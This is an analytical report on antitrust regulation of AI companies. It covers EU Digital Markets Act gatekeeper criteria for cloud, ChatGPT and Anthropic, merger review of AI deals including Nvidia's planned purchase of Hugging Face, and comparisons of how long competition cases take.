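### What the cloud duties offer an AI developer

Several of the Act's duties could help a developer that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft. Both companies also build AI models, and a cloud provider can see a good deal about its customers' operations. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business customers to compete with them. It must let them move their data out free of charge, and it may not hinder people from switching between services they reach through its platform or impose disproportionate conditions on a customer that ends its contract. It must also give outside suppliers of supporting services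 the same hardware and software features that it uses for its own. A developer might invoke this last duty to get its model running on AWS as smoothly as Amazon's models do, though nobody has yet tested how far this duty applies to cloud services.

None of these duties requires a cloud provider to sell computing power to anyone. The Act requires fair and non-discriminatory terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. Its ban on self-preferencing concerns ranking, and the definition of ranking leaves out cloud services. If chips are short, Microsoft can supply its own model teams first and sell what remains to outside developers at the highest price they will pay. That is a bigger problem for a company trying to train a frontier model than the difficulty of moving its data.

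The Act also protects only business users established in the EU and end users there. An American developer that trains a model in a rented data centre in Texas gets nothing from the designation, unless perhaps it contracts through a European subsidiary. The most likely beneficiaries are European developers, and firms that run other people's models for European customers. The designation does not help them in dealings with Google, Oracle or CoreWeave, because the Commission did not investigate those companies' clouds.

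A third investigation, also opened in November 2025, could close some of these gaps. It examines whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, and Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that it was still running on the day of the designations. The Commission must publish its findings by 18 May 2027, 18 months after opening the investigation. It can then extend a duty from one kind of core platform service to another by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within two months, or four if they ask for more time. This could extend the duty of fair access to cloud computing without a new law. That would help AI developers more than the designations, because the EU's separate Data Act already gives customers of every cloud provider some rights to switch.

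### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to the public. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes it as a "very large online search engine", a label that requires 45 million monthly users but not market power. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the Commission sees ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", though they expect the test for it to be harder to meet.

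OpenAI has to publish European user numbers for ChatGPT's search function, and they have grown very fast.

| Reporting period ends | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI warns against using its figure for anything except that law. The Commission could demand a separate count for the Digital Markets Act, but that count would have to be three-quarters lower than the latest figure to bring ChatGPT below 45 million users.

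OpenAI also passes the size test. A high market value is enough, regardless of European turnover, and investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, more than five times the threshold. A search engine's business users are the firms whose websites appear in its index. There must be far more than 10,000 of them in the EU, although OpenAI might dispute whose index it is when ChatGPT draws on another company's search results.

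That leaves the three-year test. ChatGPT's search function launched in October 2024 and had 11.2 million users, so 2024 does not count. The average for 2025 was well over 45 million, and 2026 is not in doubt. If the 2027 average also exceeds 45 million, OpenAI will meet every threshold at the end of that year. It would then have until about the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which would have to decide by about May. The duties would apply from around November 2028, four years after the search function launched.

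An investigation like the cloud cases would not be much faster. If the Commission opened one in January 2027 and met its twelve-month target, the duties would start in July 2028, about four months sooner. The Commission would also have to prove what it could soon have presumed from the numbers.

The Act has a lighter form of designation for companies that do not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. The Commission can then impose only some of the duties, such as interoperability and data portability. It cannot impose the ban on self-preferencing, the limits on combining personal data or the duty to share search data, which are among the most important for a search engine. This option would suit a service that is about to tip a market, but the investigation still has a twelve-month target.

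As a full gatekeeper, OpenAI would face all of the Act's gatekeeper obligations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How ChatGPT might force the EU to rethink its gatekeeper rules*, expects obligations on user choice, data separation and equal treatment of other companies. The duty to share search data benefits any company that runs a search engine. On the Act's wording, Google could therefore ask for OpenAI's data, even though OpenAI is the newcomer most likely to take searches away from it. The Commission could limit this through a specification decision, as it limited who may receive Google's data, but it would still have to explain why it was putting new burdens on Google's strongest challenger.

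### ChatGPT as a virtual assistant

The other category that might fit is the virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that handles requests or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The law's drafters had voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri in mind. As of April 2026, the Commission had not designated any virtual assistants.

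A chatbot that books a table or opens a music app meets this definition because it connects the user to another service, while one that only answers from its own training does not. OpenAI began adding other companies' apps to ChatGPT in October 2025, at first outside the EU. The more tasks ChatGPT hands to these apps, the better it fits the definition.

ChatGPT would easily meet the threshold for end users. Anyone who asks the assistant a question once a month counts, even if they never use web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine stress that search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. OpenAI does not publish the total, but it must be at least 185.6 million. The threshold for business users would be harder to meet, because it requires 10,000 of them to be established in the EU. For an assistant, business users are developers who, during the year, offered an assistant application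 or a way to reach an existing application through the assistant. Shops and publishers do not count if ChatGPT only reads their pages.

Whether OpenAI has that many depends on which apps count. Customers have built many "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with special instructions, since late 2023. If the Commission treated each commercial one as an assistant application, OpenAI might have passed 10,000 some time ago. If only outside apps count, 2026 is the first full year in which it could have reached 10,000, and the three-year presumption could not apply before 2029. An investigation would therefore save considerable time for this category.

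The Commission could treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a virtual assistant, because the Act counts different kinds of services as separate even when a company offers them in one product. The virtual assistant label would add a useful obligation, since a gatekeeper must give other companies, free of charge, the same access to the features its assistant controls as its own services get. That would stop OpenAI from, for example, letting its own shopping service use a customer's saved preferences through the assistant while shutting out competing shops that the customer wanted to use.

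### Anthropic and models sold to firms

Anthropic easily passes the size test, since investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026. But it earns most of its money by selling other firms access to its Claude models, and it is hard to say which core platform service that is.

Like ChatGPT, Claude could count as a search engine or a virtual assistant, but it has a much smaller audience. It gained web search only in 2025, so it could not pass the three-year test for search engines before the end of 2027 even if it had 45 million European users.

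Anthropic's business services might count as cloud computing, and market researchers already include the company in their cloud figures. But the Act's method of counting users fits Anthropic even worse than it fits AWS. If a European bank builds a customer-service bot on Claude and 20 million people use it, they are the bank's users, and Anthropic gains only one customer. The bank is not offering cloud services from Anthropic's infrastructure either, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Anthropic could therefore supply half the companies in Europe without approaching either user threshold.

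The Commission could use an investigation to designate a firm that falls below the numerical thresholds, but it would still have to show that access to a model is a cloud computing service and that it is an important gateway for businesses to reach their users. The second point would be hard to show, because a business usually uses a model to make its product, as a factory uses electricity, rather than to reach its customers. A firm could therefore hold a very strong position as a supplier of models and still fall outside the Act.

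### Britain, Germany and Japan

British law does not limit designation to a list of services. Under a 2024 act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company Strategic Market Status in any digital activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The only numerical threshold is turnover, which must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. A developer that sells to businesses can meet it as easily as one with a popular app. The CMA normally has nine months to decide. Its assessment must look at least five years ahead, though few people would trust a forecast about AI over that period.

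The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, the written summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which answers conversationally. It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that decision under review. Someone in Britain can therefore get much the same answer from AI Mode and Gemini, but only AI Mode is covered by the designation. Excluding Gemini made some sense when few people used it in place of search, but it also gives Google a reason to steer people towards the assistant.

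In Britain, the CMA writes conduct requirements for each designated company, and consults on them first, instead of applying a fixed set of duties. The requirements it proposed for Google in January 2026 would let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, and would cover fair ranking, choice screens and data portability. The publishers' option has no exact counterpart among the EU's duties, which shows the advantage of tailored rules. The disadvantage is that designation must be followed by a second round of work before anything changes. A CMA inquiry group recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider both AWS and Microsoft for Strategic Market Status in cloud computing.

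Germany's section 19a, in force since January 2021, is broader still. The Federal Cartel Office can declare a company to be of "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then forbid it particular practices, such as favouring its own products. The declaration covers the whole company, so the office would not have to decide whether a Microsoft AI product is a search engine or an assistant. It has made declarations about Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, but not about an independent AI developer. The Digital Markets Act allows national competition rules of this kind as long as they do not contradict a Commission decision. Japan's law, fully in force since December 2025, is narrower. It applies to Apple and Google and covers only smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. The two companies must let other companies' apps use the phone's functions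 on the same terms as their own apps, which should help rival assistants, but the law does not cover cloud computing or the supply of models.

### Whether to amend the Act for AI now

The European Commission has ruled out amending the Act for now, leaving the criteria for gatekeepers unchanged. According to its *DMA Review*, officials must first determine whether an AI product is part of a service they have already designated or a separate service. If it is separate, they will consider the virtual assistant category. They will also look at whether AI calls for some "targeted modification" of the Act. Their concerns include access to cloud computing for training and running models, as well as interoperability, self-preferencing and data.

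Critics blame the fixed categories in the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Bertuzzi doubts that they can cover a technology that changes this fast, and points to the mismatch between the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA). For example, the DSA already treats ChatGPT as a very large search engine, but the DMA does not yet apply to it. Adding categories would not remove that delay, because it comes from the DMA's three-year test, which is meant to exclude services that are only briefly popular.

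An amendment would also be slow. The Commission proposed the original Act in December 2020, the EU adopted it in September 2022, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024. At the same pace, an amendment proposed in January 2027 would bind its first company in about April 2030. If the Commission first held the Act's market investigation into new kinds of service, which can take 18 months, that date could move to late 2031. For consumer assistants, using the existing law would be quicker, even with its awkward definition.

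The case for amending the Act is stronger for the sale of models to firms, which the existing law does not cover. A developer that sells a start-up access to its model could study how the start-up uses it, launch a competing product and then raise the start-up's price or cut it off. The Act forbids a gatekeeper to use its business customers' data in this way, but only for a listed service. For now, though, most of these customers can switch to another developer, and a rule written today might target practices that soon stop mattering. The rule would also apply to the independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and not only to Google. A market investigation would be a sensible compromise, because it is the part of the process that the Commission can start by itself and it does not commit the Commission to further action. If one or two firms did come to dominate the supply of models, having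 the findings ready would shorten the wait for a law by up to a year and a half.

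## Merger review of AI deals, from OpenAI to Hugging Face

In America and the EU, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait before they combine. This makes merger review competition authorities' fastest permanent tool. But most important AI deals since 2019 have avoided the full procedure, because the larger company bought a minority stake, or hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology, instead of buying the business. Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, is an ordinary purchase, and the American Justice Department is already asking questions about it.

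### How the waiting periods work

| | America | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a filing | Mainly the value of the deal | The companies' turnover |
| First look | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions |
| In-depth review | Until 30 days after the companies hand over the requested documents | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |
| Who can block the deal | A court, at the agency's request | The Commission itself |

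The American filing threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. Deals above that amount but not above $535.5 million must be filed only if the companies also meet a size test. The FTC and the Justice Department agree which of them will examine a filing. If 30 days are not enough, that agency sends a "second request", a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. The agency gets another 30 days once the companies have complied, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*. Large American investigations commonly take close to a year.

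The waiting period exists because merged companies are hard to separate. It gives the agencies time to go to court before a merger does harm or can no longer be undone (FTC, 2023). The FTC began trying to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after letting them through.

The wait also means that delay hurts the companies. A company waiting to complete a purchase gets none of the deal's benefits, whereas a defendant in a monopolisation case usually keeps its contracts and profits during litigation. The deal may collapse as employees leave or markets change, so authorities can stop a merger without winning a judgment.

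In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly all smartphones, for $40 billion. Arm licensed its designs to many of Nvidia's competitors and learned about their plans in the process, and the FTC feared that Nvidia would use this position against them. The FTC filed a complaint in December 2021, while British and EU officials carried out their own in-depth reviews. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, seventeen months after agreeing to it and before any judge had ruled on the merits.

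### Large stakes without control

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which is a lower bar than control. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back with Microsoft's support.

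The CMA closed the inquiry in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained control since, so there was no new merger to review. The 2019 change was too old to review, because British law generally gives the CMA only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public. Joel Bamford, who oversaw mergers at the CMA, said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health".

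This inquiry took fifteen months, mostly because the legal deadlines start only when the authority opens a formal review. It also showed an advantage of investing early, since in 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any revenue and few officials had reason to care who influenced it. By the time that influence mattered, Microsoft had held it for several years. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had run into a similar problem in 2023, when it concluded that OpenAI had done too little business in Germany in 2019 for German merger law to apply.

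Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon's investment in September 2024 because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small. Two months later, the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Court papers in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. American filing rules mainly cover voting shares, so an investor can generally buy a large non-voting stake without filing.

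### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC used a different power to study these deals, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information. Its staff published the study a year later, describing three ways the partnerships could affect competition (FTC, 2025).

The first was exclusivity. The cloud companies had obtained rights over some of the developers' decisions, and some terms limited the developers' freedom to work with others. OpenAI, for example, had to get its computing power from Microsoft for years. The second was spending commitments, which required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. If an investor provides $4 billion and $3 billion of it comes back as cloud revenue, the investor has also secured a large customer that rival clouds cannot easily win. The developer then adapts its software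 to that cloud's chips, which makes leaving more expensive. The third was information. A cloud company could learn about a developer's technology and finances while building competing models.

The staff did not conclude that any of this was illegal, and the study changed no contracts. The staff also left many contract details out of the public version. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair days later, wrote that the agency should be "a vigilant competition watchman" in AI, according to the law firm Proskauer.

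Exclusivity has since become less of a concern. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January 2025, and OpenAI now has other suppliers. But the spending commitments have grown. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Banning cloud companies from investing in AI developers could make concentration worse. OpenAI and Anthropic needed enormous sums to compete with Google, and cloud companies were among the few investors willing to provide them. In the Google search case, the Justice Department dropped its proposed limits on Google's AI investments after Anthropic argued that losing Google's money would help its larger competitors. Limits on exclusivity and on the investor's access to information would address most of the FTC's concerns while still allowing the investments. Authorities can impose such limits through merger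 review only if they have jurisdiction, which they often lack over minority stakes.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Since 2024, large technology companies have also made deals that critics call "reverse acquihires", in which they take over much of what makes a start-up valuable but leave the company in existence.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | What the larger company got |
|---|---|---|---|
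| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | A licence and most of about 70 staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | A licence, the founders and some researchers |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | A 49% non-voting stake and the chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers |
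| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | A licence, the chief executive, the president and other key staff |

Three American senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, cited the Scale AI and Windsurf deals in a letter asking the agencies to act. The American merger-filing law, from 1976, covers purchases of shares and assets. *Mergers and Acquisitions*, a legal manual, notes that an exclusive licence may count as an acquisition. A non-exclusive licence generally does not, because the start-up can still license the same technology to others. Employment contracts do not count either.

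British and EU officials have been willing to treat deals as mergers even when they aren't structured that way. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with part of Inflection, because it had taken nearly the whole team along with their know-how. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users in Britain. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but could not review it. Inflection's turnover was too low, and the seven member states that had asked the Commission to step in withdrew their requests after a court ruling on referrals that month.

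The Groq deal raises a more serious competition concern because Groq made chips that rivalled Nvidia's. Groq's chips are designed for inference, which means running a finished model instead of training it. According to *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of this work, but the talks ended when Nvidia announced the deal, and OpenAI agreed to buy more from Nvidia. Groq can still license its designs to anyone, but they will lose value quickly if the engineers who would have improved them now work for Nvidia.

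The senators point out that the American agencies can investigate such deals even when nobody has to file, but the agencies then lose the waiting period. Nvidia announced a processor containing Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Reports that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review came only in September (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A court could still cancel the licence, but it could hardly order engineers to go back to their old employer. Requiring companies to file when they license a firm's technology and hire its key staff would restore the waiting period, and it seems the most useful change America could make to its merger law for AI.

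### Run:ai and the fight over small companies

Nvidia agreed in April 2024 to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers divide work among their AI chips. Run:ai had almost no revenue in Europe, but EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* describes how the deal still reached the European Commission. Italy's competition authority used its power to "call in" deals that fall below its normal thresholds if it sees concrete risks to competition. It then asked the Commission to take over under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer deals to the Commission.

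The review was quick. Nvidia filed on 15 November 2024 (Hirst, 2024, *Nvidia files Run.ai deal to EU merger regulator*), and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December, 25 working days later. The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre graphics chips, but found that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai's software. Campaigners quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* wanted an in-depth investigation and argued that authorities should be more willing to prohibit such deals.

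Although its deal had been approved, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court on 10 January 2025 to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request. Its first argument, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarises, relies on the *Illumina* ruling of September 2024. The EU's top court held there that the Commission may not accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal under its own law. Italy had such a power, but Nvidia calls it "loosely defined" and says it leaves companies unable to predict which deals will face review. Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late.

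Discretionary call-in powers do make it harder for companies to predict whether a deal needs approval. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia RunAI referral* notes that the top court wanted them to be able to find this out "quickly and easily". But a turnover threshold that companies can apply with certainty will miss the start-ups that matter most in AI, because buyers often pay enormous prices for them before they earn much. Several other member states have call-in powers like Italy's, according to Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail*.

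The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026 on whether the Commission could carry out the merger review, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice. The review took five weeks, but the lawsuit will have taken 23 months to reach a first ruling. Appeals against prohibitions are slow too. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, reports that in September 2026 the same court upheld the Commission's September 2023 decision to stop Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli. The ban held throughout those three years, so the delay did not harm competition. The judges also accepted that a purchase that adds only a few tenths of a per cent to a company's market share can be unlawful if it helps preserve a dominant position. That could matter to a company such as Nvidia when it buys a business in a neighbouring market, although Schrepel stresses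 that the ruling is narrow and that Booking can still appeal.

### Why Hugging Face falls below the EU threshold

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. American law requires a filing because the price is almost a hundred times the threshold. The EU's main test is based on turnover instead, and requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, puts Hugging Face's annual worldwide revenue at only $150 million, or roughly €130 million.

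An alternative EU test lowers the threshold to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face would have to earn more than three-quarters of its estimated $150 million revenue in the EU to reach even that threshold. The revenue that counts is probably lower, because the estimate reflects the company's current yearly rate and the EU uses sales in the last full financial year.

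The Commission will therefore probably need a referral, and the Run:ai ruling will affect which countries can make one. If Nvidia wins, a country that has only a call-in power could no longer refer the deal. Germany and Austria might still be able to, because both have thresholds based on a deal's price. Germany's is €400 million, though it applies only if the company being bought has substantial operations there. If Nvidia loses, Italy could use its call-in power to refer the deal, as it did with Run:ai.

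### The case for and against the purchase

Developers upload AI models and data to Hugging Face, and others download them to use or adapt. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, counts more than three million models and 18 million developers. Most of the models carry licences that let anyone copy them, so Nvidia could not restrict access to them. The unsigned blog post *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals, Why Nvidia Must Face Antitrust Head-On* (2026) argues persuasively that Hugging Face is valuable because developers are in the habit of using it. They look there first for new models, and a great deal of software downloads models from it automatically. Licensing technology and hiring engineers would not give Nvidia that position, so it had to buy the whole company and accept a review.

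Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan. Nvidia could rank its own models higher in search results or put less work into the tools that help models run on AMD's and Intel's chips. It could also study what developers download to learn before its competitors do which kinds of chip developers will need.

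Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. It has a commercial reason to want open models to thrive, since companies that run their own models need to buy or rent chips, and most of those are Nvidia's, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon are all designing chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. But Nvidia has no such reason to help open models run well on AMD chips. A gradual decline in support for rival chips would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary budget decisions.

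By late October, the Justice Department had not publicly issued a second request. Its questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The department told reporters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which suggests it is not eager to block the deal.

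The European debate is largely about independence from foreign technology. Hugging Face has French founders and about half its staff in Paris. Ossowski (2026) argues in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that open models let European governments and small companies run AI on their own servers without relying on the largest American developers. An opinion piece in Brussels Report urges the Commission to approve the deal for much the same reason. Ten civil society organisations want an investigation instead. Bologa reports their warning that Europe could swap dependence on other people's models for dependence on Nvidia's chips.

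Both sides have a point, but neither argument quite fits the legal test, which concerns competition. Europe can already use open models without this sale. The relevant comparison is with an independent Hugging Face. According to the blog post, the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in late 2025 to stay neutral.

### Promises attached to approvals

An authority that worries about Nvidia's conduct but sees benefits in the deal may be tempted to make the company's promise of openness a binding condition. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects this promise to become the central issue in the reviews.

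The evidence on such conditions is discouraging but thin. The economist John Kwoka collected studies of completed American mergers in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015). Prices rose after most of these mergers, and the increases were larger where the authorities had accepted promises about conduct than where they had made the companies sell businesses. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, objected that his sample was small and unrepresentative. Their criticism especially weakens the comparison between remedies, because few of the mergers involved promises about conduct.

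A 2017 FTC study examined the agency's merger orders from 2006 to 2012. Competition recovered in every case where a company had sold a complete, running business, but in only about 70% of cases where it had sold a narrower set of assets. The FTC also judged its remedies for mergers between suppliers and customers successful. This is more encouraging for a deal like Hugging Face, but there were only a handful of these cases and the agency was evaluating its own remedies.

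In 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had broken its commitments. The finding came more than five years after the approval, which shows how long a condition can take to test. It is poor evidence about Nvidia's reliability, because American export controls had stopped the company from selling its best chips in China, and the United States and China were in a trade dispute.

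If authorities approve the Hugging Face deal with conditions, they should choose ones that outsiders can check. They could require Nvidia to fund the tools for rival chips at a fixed level and to publish any change to how the site ranks models. Handing those tools to an independent foundation would be safer, because Nvidia would have no control over how well they worked.

### Growth from within and blocked sales

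Merger review does not cover a company's growth without acquisitions. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, partly because officials feared that Arm's owner would compete with the companies that license Arm's designs. Arm has since started to compete in data-centre chips itself, without buying anyone. Bologa notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control over the designs to gain an advantage there. That conduct case has no statutory deadline, and the FTC would have to prove wrongdoing. France's investigation of Nvidia's conduct was still unfinished in July 2026, almost three years after officials raided the company's French offices, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

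Blocking a merger can also do harm. Many investors fund start-ups hoping to sell them to a larger company, and they might put less money into new challengers if authorities made such sales too difficult. Some companies need a buyer to survive. Amazon dropped its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the European Commission raised objections, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

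But other companies have done well after a failed sale. Arm went public in September 2023 at a valuation of more than $54 billion, well above Nvidia's original offer. The design software company Figma went public in 2025, a year and a half after Adobe abandoned its bid. A start-up that cannot sell to the dominant company in its industry may also find a different buyer, probably at a lower price. Hugging Face seems to have had that option, since the blog post reports interest from Salesforce, which sells business software and does not make AI chips.

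## How the cases compare in speed and effect

The European Commission ordered Meta to allow rival assistants on WhatsApp six months after it opened its investigation. In the American Microsoft case, the protocol documents were not complete until almost thirteen years after the suit. Faster cases did not consistently achieve more. The break-up of AT&T took effect nine years after the suit and had one of the largest measured results, while Microsoft's browser menu took little more than two years and had little effect on the market.

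In the table, the figures in brackets are years from the opening of proceedings to the practical effect.

| Case | Conduct begins | Proceedings open | First binding order | Practical effect | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T patents | Long before the suit | January 1949 | January 1956 | January 1956 (7.0) | 17% more citations by other companies, almost none in telephone equipment |
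| AT&T break-up | Long before the suit | November 1974 | January 1982 | January 1984 (9.1) | 19% more patents in Bell's fields |
| IBM | 1960s or earlier | January 1969 | None | Software sold separately from June 1969 (0.4) | Change came perhaps five years sooner |
| Microsoft, America | Mid-1990s | May 1998 | November 2002, after an injunction that failed on appeal | Contracts 2002 (4.5), protocols 2011 (13) | 49 protocol licensees, no challenger to Windows |
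| Microsoft servers, EU | 1998 | December 1998 (complaint) | March 2004 | Late 2007 (8.9) | Microsoft's share rose from 35–40% to 70–75% |
| Microsoft browser menu, EU | 1990s | Late 2007 (complaint) | December 2009 | March 2010 (2.3) | Internet Explorer lost two points at most |
| Google Shopping, EU | January 2008 | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2017 (6.8) | Rivals' sites got under 0.5% of clicks in the product box |
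| Google Android, EU | 2011 | April 2015 | July 2018 | October 2018 (3.5) | Google lost less than one point |
| Google search, America | By about 2010 | October 2020 | December 2025 | Contract limits February 2026 (5.3) | None yet |
| Meta, America | 2012 and 2014 | December 2020 | None | None | Meta won in November 2025 |
| Nvidia and Arm | September 2020 | December 2021 (FTC complaint) | None | Nvidia gave up in February 2022 (0.2) | Arm stayed independent |
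| WhatsApp, EU | October 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Free access from May 2026 (0.4) | ChatGPT and Poke returned |
| Google's Android and search data, DMA | Duties apply from March 2024 | January 2026 | July 2026 | Due from January to the end of July 2027 (1.0 to 1.5) | None yet |

An order can take longer to have a practical effect than it took to win. Google started its shopping auction within three months of the decision, but Microsoft's European rivals waited three and a half years for server information on terms they could afford. In the United States, Microsoft's protocol documents remained incomplete for more than eight years after the court ordered them.

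### Official figures on case length

The European technology cases are fairly typical in length for abuse-of-dominance cases. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) found that the Commission took around four years on average to get from registering an antitrust case to a formal decision, and up to eight years in several cases. Some companies took four to eight months to answer a request for information, and others took as long as a year and a half.

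A later study from the European Commission (2024) covers decisions from 2004 to 2022 and measures their length from the complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier. Decisions prohibiting an abuse of dominance took 5.6 years on average, while cases that ended with binding commitments from the company took just under four. Across all types of antitrust case, prohibitions that followed a formal complaint took a median of 7.2 years, but there were only 17 of them. *Fixing the fix?* (Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter, 2025) gives shorter averages from another study for the Commission, about 45 months for prohibitions and 26 for commitments, probably because that study measures from a later starting point.

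These averages leave out investigations that ended without a finding. *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Jurisprudence* (2025) reports that the Commission closed 20% of its formal abuse-of-dominance investigations this way over twenty years, about half of them for lack of evidence. In America, the five suits that led to orders against AT&T, Microsoft and Google took between 3.6 and 7.2 years from complaint to order, not counting the investigations beforehand.

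The newer laws have saved time. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, partly for favouring its own services in search, according to Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters. The decision came 28 months after the case opened, compared with 79 months for the Google Shopping decision on similar conduct. The newer case still took more than twice the Commission's twelve-month target.

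Britain and the EU have also taken different routes on the same AI product. In June 2026, eight months after designating Google, the British authority imposed rules on how the company uses publishers' content in AI Overviews. The Commission opened an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case on this issue in December 2025 and was still investigating in July 2026. That procedure is slower than enforcement under the Digital Markets Act, but Malloch and colleagues report that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, thought such a case "much more effective" because it could cover conduct that the Act's fixed duties did not fit.

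The EU is also revising its ordinary procedure, but slowly. The evaluation began in March 2022, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports that the Commission did not expect member states to agree on the changes before 2027. Making interim measures easier to impose may not help much, since PYMNTS cites evidence from Germany that a looser test does not necessarily lead authorities to use such measures more often.

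### How quickly the leading models change

Fideres, an economics consultancy, describes frontier models overtaking one another every few months, usually by a narrow margin. At that pace, the lead could change hands more than a dozen times during an average European abuse case. The leading companies change much less often than the leading models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and both companies have been near the front for years.

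Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a developer can profit from a given capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models, which need more expensive hardware, probably trail by less. A developer that stopped improving would therefore soon face free substitutes.

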